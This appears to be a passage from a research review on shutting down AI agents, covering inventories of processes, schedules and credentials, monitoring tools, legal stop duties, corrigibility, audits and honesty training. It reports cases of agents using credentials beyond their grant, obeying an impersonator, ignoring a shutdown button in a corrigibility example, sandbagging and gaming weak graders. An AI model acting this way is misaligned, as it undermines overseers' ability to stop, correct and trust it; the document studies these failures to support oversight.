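A certificate guarantees that none of the listed services will accept another action under the retired permission, and that each relevant action they accepted earlier has a record. It doesn't guarantee that every process has stopped, that the agent finished its task or that anyone has reversed what it did. It also doesn't cover services missing from the list.

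Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases without real outside services. In some cases, the agent had already scheduled an action. Cancelling the task didn't prevent the action in either of two runs, and freezing new grants without a fence didn't prevent it in the one run with that setup. With a freeze and a fence together, the service rejected the action in both runs. These results confirm that the software follows the design, but they don't show that existing services could support it.

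The lack of an inventory may be the main obstacle to stopping an agent. Zhu and Wang show that if a service can neither list its outstanding work nor install a fence, no verifier can always give the right answer, so the verdict has to be "indeterminate". In the demo example, the hosting company would need to check each time it received the token whether the user's permission was still valid. An ordinary scheduler runs whatever is in its table, so someone would have to add a similar check to it.

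An agent is also harder to stop when it can use credentials it wasn't given. Revoking the PocketOS agent's own permission wouldn't have blocked the token it found in a file, because the token didn't derive from that permission. To block the token, the operators would have had to know that the agent could reach it.

### Coordinated and recursive shutdown

Lu proposes a simpler arrangement for environments where developers test agents. The environment records all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions used for them, and the agents can't alter these records. When a test has to end, a shutdown controller looks up the related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. Lu calls this coordinated shutdown.

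In the demo example, such a controller would have found the scheduled job and the token without asking the agent. Lu concedes that the controller can stop only what the evaluators still control and may be unable to reverse a change to another organisation's system.

Metere's supervisor used recursive shutdown on an agent's processes, and Reid and colleagues suggest it for sub-agents. A parent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to shut down too, and they can pass the signal on to any sub-agents they have started. This doesn't require a complete list, because each agent only needs a record of its own sub-agents. But one failure can keep the signal from reaching all the agents below it. A parent that has crashed can't send the signal, and one that has lost its record of a sub-agent through compaction won't signal that sub-agent. Lu's controller wouldn't have this problem, because its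 records don't depend on the parent.

To deal with orphaned sub-agents, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents shut themselves down after a time limit. They also suggest capping the number of sub-agents and the resources they use, which limits the damage from any that remain.

Time limits are the best counterexample to the inventory argument because they work even on things that everyone has forgotten. They reduce the harm from an incomplete inventory, but they don't replace the inventory when someone needs to stop an agent immediately. If the agent in the demo example had set the loop, the scheduled job and the token to expire at five o'clock on Thursday, all three would have ended without a list. But a user who wanted to stop them on Wednesday would still have had to find them, and the expiry wouldn't have restored the configuration file. A short limit can also end work that people still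 need.

Some actions can't be cancelled once they are under way. For these, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) recommends that the system record what someone should do to compensate, or a limited plan for repairing the effects. It also recommends that when an agent terminates, the system cancel pending requests, revoke tokens and close sessions, then save a final record.

Even a perfect inventory may list things an operator has no power to shut down. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Within a single organisation, the operator can stop every agent. Elsewhere, it may have to ask another company to act, and the inventory mainly helps it work out whom to ask.

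### Shutdown for the systems an agent creates

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described a related requirement before agents like these existed. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. The system must also preserve their ability to do this as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. An agent that shuts down on request but leaves behind sub-agents that ignore the request would not be corrigible.

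Their paper shows that a promising design fails this requirement. It concerns an idealised agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The agent pursues a normal goal, *U*_N, unless someone presses its shutdown button, and then pursues a shutdown goal, *U*_S. To stop the agent from trying to prevent or cause the button press, the designers add a correction to the shutdown score:

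*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*_S | pressed; *a*]

Here E is the expected value and *a* is the action the agent takes before anyone decides whether to press the button. The correction makes the agent's expected score the same whether or not someone presses it.

Suppose the agent has to write a program to control heavy machinery on a building site. A program that responds to the shutdown button has an expected score of 99 on the normal goal and 10 on the shutdown goal. A program that ignores the button is slightly quicker to write, so its expected score is 100 on the normal goal, but −1,000 on the shutdown goal. If someone presses the button, the agent's total, including the correction in parentheses, is 10 + (99 − 10) = 99 with the first program and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 with the second. The agent therefore writes the program that ignores the button, because the correction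 cancels the whole penalty. The scores are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the penalty.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a later design that treats sub-agents and successors as separate requirements and is meant to satisfy both. Whether it does depends on several conditions, including physical safeguards in the agent's construction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly. Its definition requires an agent to shut down on request in specified circumstances and not to try to prevent such requests. The paper leaves aside whether people can still shut the system down as it evolves. An agent could perhaps meet that definition while its monitoring loop kept running.

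This research is mostly about agents' incentives, whereas the inventory argument is about what people or agents know. An agent willing to shut down everything it had started could still miss a scheduled job it had no record of. A good inventory outside the agent's control could also help people stop an agent unwilling to cooperate.

Soares and colleagues also raise two practical problems that apply to ordinary agents. The first is that an agent trying to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might waste resources checking it repeatedly, and an agent that kept checking its inventory could do the same. The second is that "shut down" has no clear meaning halfway through a construction project. Stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would require parts of the system to stay active for hours or days.

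### Legal duties to stop

The EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a "halt in a safe state". Perez says the requirement leaves open what a safe state is. In the demo example, killing every process at once would leave the site with weakened protection. If a safe state includes restoring that protection, whoever stops the agent has to know about the configuration file.

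The Act also requires organisations to suspend high-risk systems they use when they have reason to think certain risks exist. According to Perez, it doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may resume. It matters who may give the order because an agent may obey the wrong person. In a case Perez cites from *Agents of Chaos*, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator privileges.

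Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Usually nobody had clear legal authority to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, while people usually lacked the technical means in cases of physical harm and AI agents. People may stop harmful systems more often than the 80 percent figure suggests, because an incident that someone stops early is less likely to reach a public database.

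Perez compares agents to a railway, where halting one train affects others and people have to coordinate across the network. Control over agents is also divided among model developers, cloud companies, users and others, so stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone could halt it. Companies could comply only if they knew where those sites were, so the duty would in effect require some form of inventory.

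## Who should keep the inventory, and how it can be audited

To comply with the duty Perez proposes, a company would need a record of where its agents are active. The main candidates for keeping that record are the runtime and the model.

### The case for the runtime

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that treats the model as an "unreliable decision-making component" that may misunderstand a policy, choose an unsafe action or follow instructions planted in a document. The model therefore only proposes actions. The runtime allows each one, refuses it or asks a person, and writes the record itself. For every call it carries out, the record must contain a permission decision, a start and an end, in that order. A start without an end shows that something is unfinished.

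An inventory written by the model could contain any of the errors that Jin and colleagues worry about. It would also be least reliable when people most needed it, because they often stop an agent that is already behaving badly. For example, a planted instruction that makes an agent start a program could also make it leave that program out of the inventory.

Many of the facts in the inventory are already recorded outside the model. The operating system lists the running processes, and the company that issued a token knows whether it is still valid. Copying these facts into the model's own list adds chances for error but no new information.

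*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for outside records, proposing identifiers that show which agent is making a request, real-time monitoring, and logs of agents' activity. It noted that the company running an agent can generally see everything the agent outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. It also warned that stopping an agent may require stopping its sub-agents, and that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created one. Agentao now records which session started each sub-agent, but it would probably miss one that the agent started indirectly, for example through a script that contacts a model provider directly.

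### The case for the model

The runtime can record that a script started at ten on Monday, but not that the user needs it until a demo on Thursday. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem a semantic gap. A system monitor can detect a process writing a file, but the event looks the same whether the agent is writing a data analysis or a harmful program.

Anyone deciding what to stop needs to know what each item is for. Metere's runtime automatically ended leftover commands, including a simulation that the agent still needed. A perfect list of process numbers wouldn't have prevented this. The execution log often reveals an item's purpose, but reading it takes time, and it may not explain why the agent took a step. The model usually has the reason in its context when it acts, and could record it in a few words.

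The model may also be the only part of the system that can identify a commitment made elsewhere. If a hotel tells an agent by email that it is holding a room, no process on the agent's computer represents the reservation. The runtime stores the email, but ordinary logging software won't identify the reservation as something to cancel later. Jin and colleagues concede that a runtime can't fully infer the consequences of every external tool.

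*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) includes commitments of this kind in an agent's persistent state, along with its permissions, credentials and list of open tasks. The survey covers 435 works and finds that researchers have focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how to govern it or give it up.

The model's information about other systems still comes entirely from text it has received. One agent, Ash, wrongly believed it had deleted an email from a server it couldn't see. The model is therefore better at interpreting evidence about remote systems than at establishing their actual state.

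### Dividing the work

These arguments mostly concern different facts, so the runtime and the model can share the work. The runtime can record whether an item exists, and the model can add what it is for. The principal decides whether to keep it. In the demo example, the entry for the scheduled job might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A line in the scheduler's table that runs a script every hour | Runtime |
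| Created | Monday, 10:04 | Runtime |
| Last confirmed | Monday, 17:00 | Runtime |
| Purpose | Restarts the monitoring loop if it has stopped | Model |
| Needed until | Thursday, 15:00 | Model, from the user's request |
| Order of removal | Before the monitoring loop | Model |
| Decision | Remove after the demo | User |

The runtime of OpenDev, the coding agent that Bui describes, already keeps part of the inventory. It lists background tasks with their process numbers, status and running times, and the model can request the list through a tool. The list covers only the tasks that the runtime is tracking.

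If the model can mark an entry as finished, the inventory will contain the model's mistakes. It would be safer to let the model add information but require a fresh check of the system before an entry is closed. A note from the model, such as "the user agreed to keep the token", also shouldn't count as permission to use the token. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that follows this principle. Its records can be used to explain why an action was allowed, but never to authorize one.

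The runtime's own list can be wrong too. Claude Code's stop tool removed a task from the list while the process was still running, so the runtime also needs to check its list against the operating system.

### Following processes until the last one exits

Linux can track a set of related processes as a control group. A new process normally joins its parent's control group and stays there even if the parent exits or the process starts its own session. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a system that restricts which files and networks an agent can use. Its launcher tracks each task in a control group and removes the task's rules only when the group is empty, because background processes may keep running after the process that started the task exits.

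A task can still have influence after its group is empty. Cui and colleagues note that files and programs outside the group may still carry the markings their system uses to track a task's data. The scheduled job from the demo would also run outside the group, because the system scheduler would start it.

Control groups can require special privileges and aren't available on macOS. *MemMux* (Muku, 2026) tested a method that works without them. MemMux runs several coding agents on one computer and checks the list of processes once a second, recording which agent each process belongs to. If a process from an earlier check is no longer connected to any agent, MemMux reports an escape.

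Muku planted ten escaped processes, and MemMux reported all ten. But it would miss a process that escaped before the first check, or that escaped and ended between two checks. With ten agents, MemMux used 2.7 percent of the processor's time, above Muku's target of 2 percent.

Muku also tested what happens when someone stops an agent by killing only its first process. With three real Claude Code sessions, three other processes kept running and held about half a gigabyte of memory. MemMux and tmux, a common program for managing terminal sessions, both left no processes running. Ordinary software can therefore clean up well after a normal stop, and MemMux's advantage is detecting escapes.

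A runtime can also wait for cleanup before reporting that an agent has finished. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), a parent agent stops its children and waits for them to end before reporting its own exit. If the cleanup misses its deadline, the operator can still see the remaining processes and any errors, which a false confirmation like Claude Code's would have hidden.

### Recording permissions and effects

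Agent libOS keeps a registry of permissions. Each entry identifies the resource, what the holder may do with it, who issued the permission, when it expires, and whether it derives from another permission. An operator could use the registry to see what an agent may do, but only under permissions that the runtime manages. The registry wouldn't include a password that the agent read in a file, and it wouldn't have included the token that the PocketOS agent found.

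For actions on outside services, Agent libOS keeps a record in three stages:

1. Prepare: the runtime checks the agent's permission and saves a record of the intended action before contacting the service.
2. Send: it checks the permission again and sends the request.
3. Settle: it records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.

Suppose an agent orders a part and the runtime crashes before the shop replies. After the restart, the runtime's record still lists the outcome as "unknown", because a missing reply doesn't prove that the order failed. The runtime won't send the order again, though it can request a receipt if the designers provided a way to. Without this record, the model might receive only a timeout, report that the order had failed and place a second one.

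In Zhang's 33 scripted test tasks, Agent libOS allowed no unauthorized effects and refused no permitted ones. These tests mainly measured how well it enforces permissions, not whether its records would make a complete inventory. The records are also reliable only if services report outcomes accurately, and an administrator with database access could alter them.

### Monitoring below the runtime

One shell command can start many programs that the runtime's log doesn't mention. AgentSight detects them with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. It also captures the text that the agent exchanges with the model. To match this text with activity on the computer, it checks whether a process descends from the agent, whether an action comes within half a second of a model response, and whether a file name or command from the response appears in the action.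 In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the monitoring slowed the agent's work by about 3 percent on average.

These clues don't work well for the scheduled job in the demo. When it runs an hour later, it doesn't descend from the agent, and far too much time has passed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what different records would show in such a case. The runtime's log would show the agent creating the job, but not the job running. Some system monitors could connect the later run to the agent's process, but not to the model exchange that led to it. AgentSight would miss the run because it follows only the agent's own process tree.

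AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label. Processes that the agent starts inherit the label, and so do the files they write. Any other process that later opens or runs one of those files also gets the label. In one test, the labels traced a scheduled job's activity back to the exchange that had created the job. The monitoring made tasks take 4.5 to 8 percent longer.

Labels can spread to unrelated activity, for example if an agent edits a configuration file that many programs read. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent request to the model. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it still labels unrelated activity or misses a real connection, and their evidence for the tracing comes from two case studies. The method also can't follow what happens inside another company's systems.

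### Notices that a session is out of date

A record helps the model only if its contents reach the context window. OpenClaw's *Session state awareness* describes one way to get them there. OpenClaw keeps a numbered log of certain changes to each session, such as a new message from a person, a changed goal or a new sub-agent. One session can watch another, and a parent session automatically watches its sub-agents.

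If a person gives a sub-agent new instructions, for example, the parent receives a notice to catch up before acting. If the parent is up to date through change 12, it can then request every later change. Several changes in quick succession produce only one notice, so they don't fill the context. The log goes back at most 30 days. If some of the requested changes are no longer in it, the response marks a gap, and the session has to reload the full state.

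The approach is promising, because in Santos-Grueiro's tests the three strongest models almost never made an unauthorized change after receiving a notice. But OpenClaw's log covers sessions and not every process or token, and if the software fails to write an entry, the agent keeps working without it. So an agent can't treat the absence of a notice as proof that nothing has changed.

### How to audit an agent's inventory

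An evaluator could measure how well an agent keeps track of its running state in these steps:

1. Decide what counts as an item, which systems to cover and how long to watch them.
2. Take a snapshot before the task, covering processes, scheduled jobs, open ports, files, permissions and valid credentials.
3. Plant some known items, such as a program that detaches from its parent, to test whether the independent record finds them.
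4. Run the task while a monitor outside the agent's control records what happens.
5. Ask the agent for its inventory, first from its context alone and then with permission to check, and take a new snapshot each time.
6. Compare the agent's lists with the independent record, investigate any disagreements, and calculate completeness and accuracy.
7. Wait for delayed effects, take a final snapshot and correct the scores.

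The first question in step 5 shows what information the agent has kept, and the second shows what it can find. The planted items shouldn't count towards the agent's score, because the agent didn't start them.

Planting items is important because gaps in the evaluator's record can make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose ten items exist, but the record contains only eight. The agent lists six real items, including the two missing from the record. Its true accuracy is 6/6 and its true completeness is 6/10, but the evaluator would count those two items as errors and calculate 4/6 and 4/8.

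If the monitor finds only eight of ten planted items, the evaluator knows that the monitor misses some things, but real items may be harder to find than planted ones. The processes that Muku planted lasted several seconds, so they were easy to catch with a check every second.

The evaluator's record also has to be independent of the software under test. Muku's test of how well MemMux assigns memory to agents used MemMux's own accounting code, and Muku acknowledges that a bug in that code could have affected both sides of the comparison. The test did separately confirm that each escaped process had lost its original parent.

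Muku also recorded tools as "unsupported", instead of giving them a score of zero, when they had no way to detect escapes. An audit of agents could do the same, because an agent that cannot list its credentials has a different problem from one that can list them but leaves some out.

### When is an audit over?

Agent tests usually score the state of the system when the agent stops. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that some of the agent's requests may still be in progress at that point. They consider a result final only if nothing still pending could change it.

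To demonstrate the problem, they replayed fixed tool calls, without a model, on a service that could delay a change by up to a quarter of a second. They scored the 150 delayed runs in three ways:

| Scoring method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Score as soon as the agent stops | 0 of 150 |
| Wait for the change to finish, then score | 150 of 150 |
| Cancel the change, confirm the cancellation, then score | 0 of 150 |

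The agent took the same actions in all three cases. The researchers built the delays into the test, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it affects real evaluations.

Unfinished work can also affect the next run. Of 200 pairs of runs that shared a service, 150 had a delayed change from the first run, and in all 150 it altered the second run's result. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for the change to finish before resetting the service. Resetting it earlier wouldn't have been enough, because the change could have arrived after the reset.

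Casheekar and Tangirala also cite a real case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent left behind instructions and other material that agents in later test runs found and used. Leftovers like these could lead an evaluator auditing an inventory to penalise an agent for not listing something that an earlier agent started.

The researchers then reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly explained how they reset the environment or why they kept it. Six of the ten didn't explain what happens to unfinished background work before scoring, two explained it only partly, and the other two have no such work. Only one person classified the documents, and the benchmarks may have safeguards that their documentation doesn't mention.

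Casheekar and Tangirala propose that evaluators keep an open-effects record, which is close to an inventory. It lists each operation or resource that might still matter after a run, along with the action that created it, the system responsible, a number or name for checking it, its status when the agent stopped and what could happen to it later. The evaluator fills it in from tools and system checks, and the agent's own reports can add entries, but an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending.

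If an effect is still uncertain, the evaluator should report the result as unresolved, unless every possible outcome would lead to the same score. Scoring an inventory requires an accurate record of what can still act, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for all activity to stop. The hourly job in the demo would never finish by itself, but the evaluator could watch for a little over an hour, confirm that the job runs, and record it as still active.

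### What Wu's audits caught

The personal assistant that Wu studied had regular audits, which by the end of the study ran 827 checks. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the audits could not have fully caught any of them beforehand, although they could have given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the audits missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that checks added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence of 13 of the incidents (87 percent).

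The 0 percent figure looks worse than it is because the study excluded problems that an audit caught immediately. The 87 percent figure is a judgement about what the new checks would do, not a count of failures they stopped. It comes from Wu and the AI model that helped build the checks.

Still, the 12 incidents in unexpected categories show that an audit depends on its initial list of what to examine. If an evaluator omits open ports from that list, an agent can get a perfect score without mentioning a port it left open.

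For months, 67 of the audit's checks tested nothing. The audit software looked for each check's code in a particular field of a settings file, but these checks had their code in a field with a different name. The software ran an empty piece of text in place of each one, which produced no error, so it recorded a pass. Because of a separate fault, the audit's summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, and reported that everything was in order.

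Wu discovered the 67 empty checks while testing a new one. Wu deliberately caused the fault that the new check should detect, and the check still passed. Wu now requires this test, called sabotage validation, for every new check. An inventory audit can be tested in the same way, by planting known items to see whether the audit finds them.

A check can also stop working. One of Wu's monitoring scripts crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Wu added a file that the script updates regularly, so that a separate job can detect when the updates stop.

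### Declared state and actual state

Several of Wu's incidents involved a gap between declared state (what should exist according to the records) and actual state. An agent's inventory is declared state, and so is the line "site monitoring set up" in a memory file. An inventory's completeness and accuracy measure how closely it matches the actual state.

In one incident, a new daily job had passed its tests and was listed in the system's register of jobs, but nobody had added it to the scheduler's table. It never ran, so it produced no error message. Anyone reading the register would have thought the job was active. Comparing the register with the scheduler's table would have revealed the problem.

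Wu built a program that makes this comparison during every audit. At first it only reports differences, but after a week without any, it can start correcting them automatically. With automatic correction, a bug in the comparison repeatedly added duplicate entries to the scheduler's table, so Wu adopted the rule that "audit observes and never mutates". Evaluators have another reason to follow this rule, because correcting the system during an audit would change the state that the agent is supposed to describe.

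The comparison also has to distinguish an item that doesn't exist from one the software isn't allowed to see. Wu's tools have recorded a blocked check separately from an empty result since the 60-day backup failure, when macOS was blocking them. An agent's inventory could allow three answers: found, not found and could not check. If the agent can't see the hosting company's records on Friday, it should record "could not check" for the token, so the user knows to look in those records.

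## Can agents be trained to keep track?

Developers could use an independent record of what an agent has running for training as well as for audits, by rewarding a model when its own list matches the record. How well this works will depend on whether models are unable to keep track or just don't do it by habit, and on what else they learn from the reward.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version rests on five values, including minimising harm, which involves accounting for the foreseeable consequences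 of a model's actions, and honesty, which involves being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under a new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible and should not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details of a task themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

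In the demo example, an agent that met these aims would at least tell the user that it had weakened the site's protection. But an agent that truthfully reports everything it knows can still omit a process it has lost track of.

The Spec describes what OpenAI wants, which isn't evidence of what its models do. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model because it had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't covered. OpenAI restored limited access after it added new tests, did more alignment work, set up monitoring of whole runs, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing.

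### Teaching a small model to estimate its budget

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training. They tested whether agents can predict how much more of a budget they will use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on an easy version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with one box on a 6-by-6 grid. As in the tests described earlier, the model had to give a range for the number of tokens it still needed or answer "impossible".

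The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers to 794 examples. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and received a reward for good ones.

Before training, the model correctly judged whether the run could still succeed in 25.5 percent of cases. Fine-tuning alone raised this to about 90 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model could already make this judgment and only needed the right answer format.

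Part of the gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Half of the test cases were possible and half impossible, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent, and a model that scores only 25.5 percent is probably giving many answers in an unusable form. But the result doesn't show that the model already had the ability before training. The 794 examples could have taught it a simple rule, such as answering "impossible" once a run has used a lot of tokens. Researchers could test this by putting a few correctly formatted answers in the untrained model's prompt and measuring how close it gets to 90 percent.

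Estimating the remaining amount was harder to teach. The share of ranges that contained the true amount, called coverage, rose from 10.5 percent before training to 47 percent after both stages. The midpoint of the trained model's range was typically off by 28 percent. Only ranges too wide to be useful raised coverage further. Fine-tuning the model to allow 1,000 tokens on either side brought coverage above 90 percent, but such a range can span most of the 2,500-token budget.

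Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning failed completely, and the reward formula may explain why. A range earned 1.8 × coverage × tightness, a correct "impossible" earned 0.2, and any other answer earned nothing. Lin and colleagues chose 0.2 to discourage the model from always answering "impossible". But at the untrained model's coverage, always giving a range would have earned at most 0.5 × 0.105 × 1.8, or about 0.09 per question, even if every correct range had been perfectly narrow. Always answering "impossible" earned 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. In some runs the model settled on "impossible", and in others it produced answers in an invalid format. Fine-tuning first makes good ranges common enough for the reward to reinforce them.

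The researchers also used the two-stage training on other tasks and models.

| Task | Model | Feasibility judged correctly | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (spending) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Sokoban | Llama-3.1-8B | 78.8% | 0% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | None to score |

The same model did better on two other tasks, so the 47 percent is not a general limit. The two other models on Sokoban never gave a range that contained the true remainder, so if the reward formula was the same, all their reward came from "impossible" answers.

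Models tested on a different task from the one they trained on kept only 17 to 36 percent of their reward. In two of these three tests, coverage was zero. Lin and colleagues conclude that the answer format carries over to new tasks, but the skill of estimating a budget mostly doesn't.

### From budgets to processes and credentials

Unlike a budget estimate, which is a prediction, an inventory describes the present, so an agent with the right tools can look up much of what it needs. Training might only have to teach the agent to look and to report what it finds. That improvement could come quickly, more like the gain in feasibility than the slow gain in coverage. The study by Xu and colleagues also suggests this, because their agent could answer direct questions about most of the facts missing from its reports.

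For other items, the model doesn't have the information, and training can't supply it. A model can't learn to work out what a token permits when the token is a random string, or to notice a process that the runtime started without reporting it. But it can learn to check with the issuer, or to tell the user that it doesn't know.

An agent also needs a different check for each kind of item. If skill at these checks carries over as poorly as skill at budget estimation did, an agent trained to list its processes might still fail to list its credentials. Lin and colleagues trained only small models, though, and larger ones may generalise better.

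### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried training models directly to report honestly on themselves. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession, a second output that the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything uncertain. A separate model grades the confession for honesty alone, and this grade doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for the task and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

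OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4 percent. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of those cases.

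In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both outputs. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader caught fewer bad letters, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

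*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same weak grader could reward cheating on a task but honesty in the confession that follows. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. The trick then earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick may also fool the grader half the time. But an honest confession should convince the grader more often than that, because the model can easily show how the trick worked, so honesty earns more reward.

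Their follow-up compares confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehaviour broke a specific instruction. When it hadn't misbehaved, training changed little, because the confessions were already mostly correct. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. This gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't admit that it was trying to stay under the limit.

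Confession training could also affect how the model does its ordinary work, because the model uses the same weights (the numbers it learns in training) for both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is off while the model does its main task.

Neither arrangement helps with facts the model never had. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If a tool falsely confirmed that it had stopped a process, as Claude Code's stop tool did, an honest agent would report that the process had ended, and a grader with only the session's record would probably accept the report.

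OpenAI's method doesn't need correct answers, so developers can use it on any training task. But without correct answers, training can't fix a mistake that the model and the grader share. Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. A user who never mentioned scheduled jobs might get a full list of the instructions the agent followed that doesn't mention the job still running.

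### Rewarding an accurate inventory

Confession training doesn't use correct answers, but for running state an independent record can provide them. A developer could give the agent tasks in a test environment, use a monitor the agent can't alter to record what it starts and changes, and ask it for an inventory without warning. The reward would depend on how well the inventory matches the record.

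F1, which combines completeness and accuracy, is an obvious choice for the score. In the demo example, eight items existed and the agent listed five, four of which were real, so it would score about 0.62. If it had listed only the monitoring loop, it would have had perfect accuracy but an F1 of 0.22.

However, F1 encourages guessing. Suppose the agent with a score of 0.62 considers adding a sixth item. If the item exists, the score rises to 10/14, or 0.71, and if it doesn't, the score falls to 8/14, or 0.57. Adding the item raises the expected score whenever its chance of existing is above about 31 percent. A model trained on this reward could learn to list things that usually exist in its training environments without checking for them.

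One remedy is to have the agent give a probability *p* that each item exists, and to penalize it by (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the item exists and 0 if it doesn't. Anything left off the list counts as *p* = 0. An agent that thinks an item has a 31 percent chance of existing then does best, on average, by reporting 31 percent. It can do better by checking, because a correct and certain answer has no penalty.

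F1 is undefined when the list and the record are both empty, so the developer also has to choose a reward for correctly answering "nothing". If that reward is high and most training tasks leave nothing behind, the model could learn to give this answer every time, much as Lin and colleagues' model learned to answer "impossible". The training set therefore needs many tasks that leave something behind.

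### What a model might learn instead

A reward based on how a report reads would be much easier to set up than one based on an independent record, but it could teach the model to sound successful. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator rewards "the report rather than the work" if it credits a claimed success without checking it. They point to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model trained to simulate computer environments. The simulator predicts what a real system would return in response to an agent's command, and another model grades the prediction.

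During training, the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the grader's instructions. This raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. In response, its developers based a tenth of the reward on automatic checks that wording can't affect, required an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, and showed the grader only the prediction, not the simulator's reasoning. The paper gives no figures for how much the phrases raised the scores or how well each change worked.

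The result is only an analogy for inventories, because the simulator was imitating a system's output, not reporting on its own work. It also doesn't mean that every grader is easy to fool. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons with GPT-4's answers.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also shows a difficulty with training agents in simulated environments. Its grader accepts any plausible process number, because a simulator can't predict the real one. That is reasonable for many tasks, but a simulated process exists only in the simulator's text, so there is no operating system to check the agent's list of processes against. If the simulator's output wrongly shows that a process has stopped, the agent may learn to trust false confirmations. Real test environments avoid this problem but are more expensive to run.

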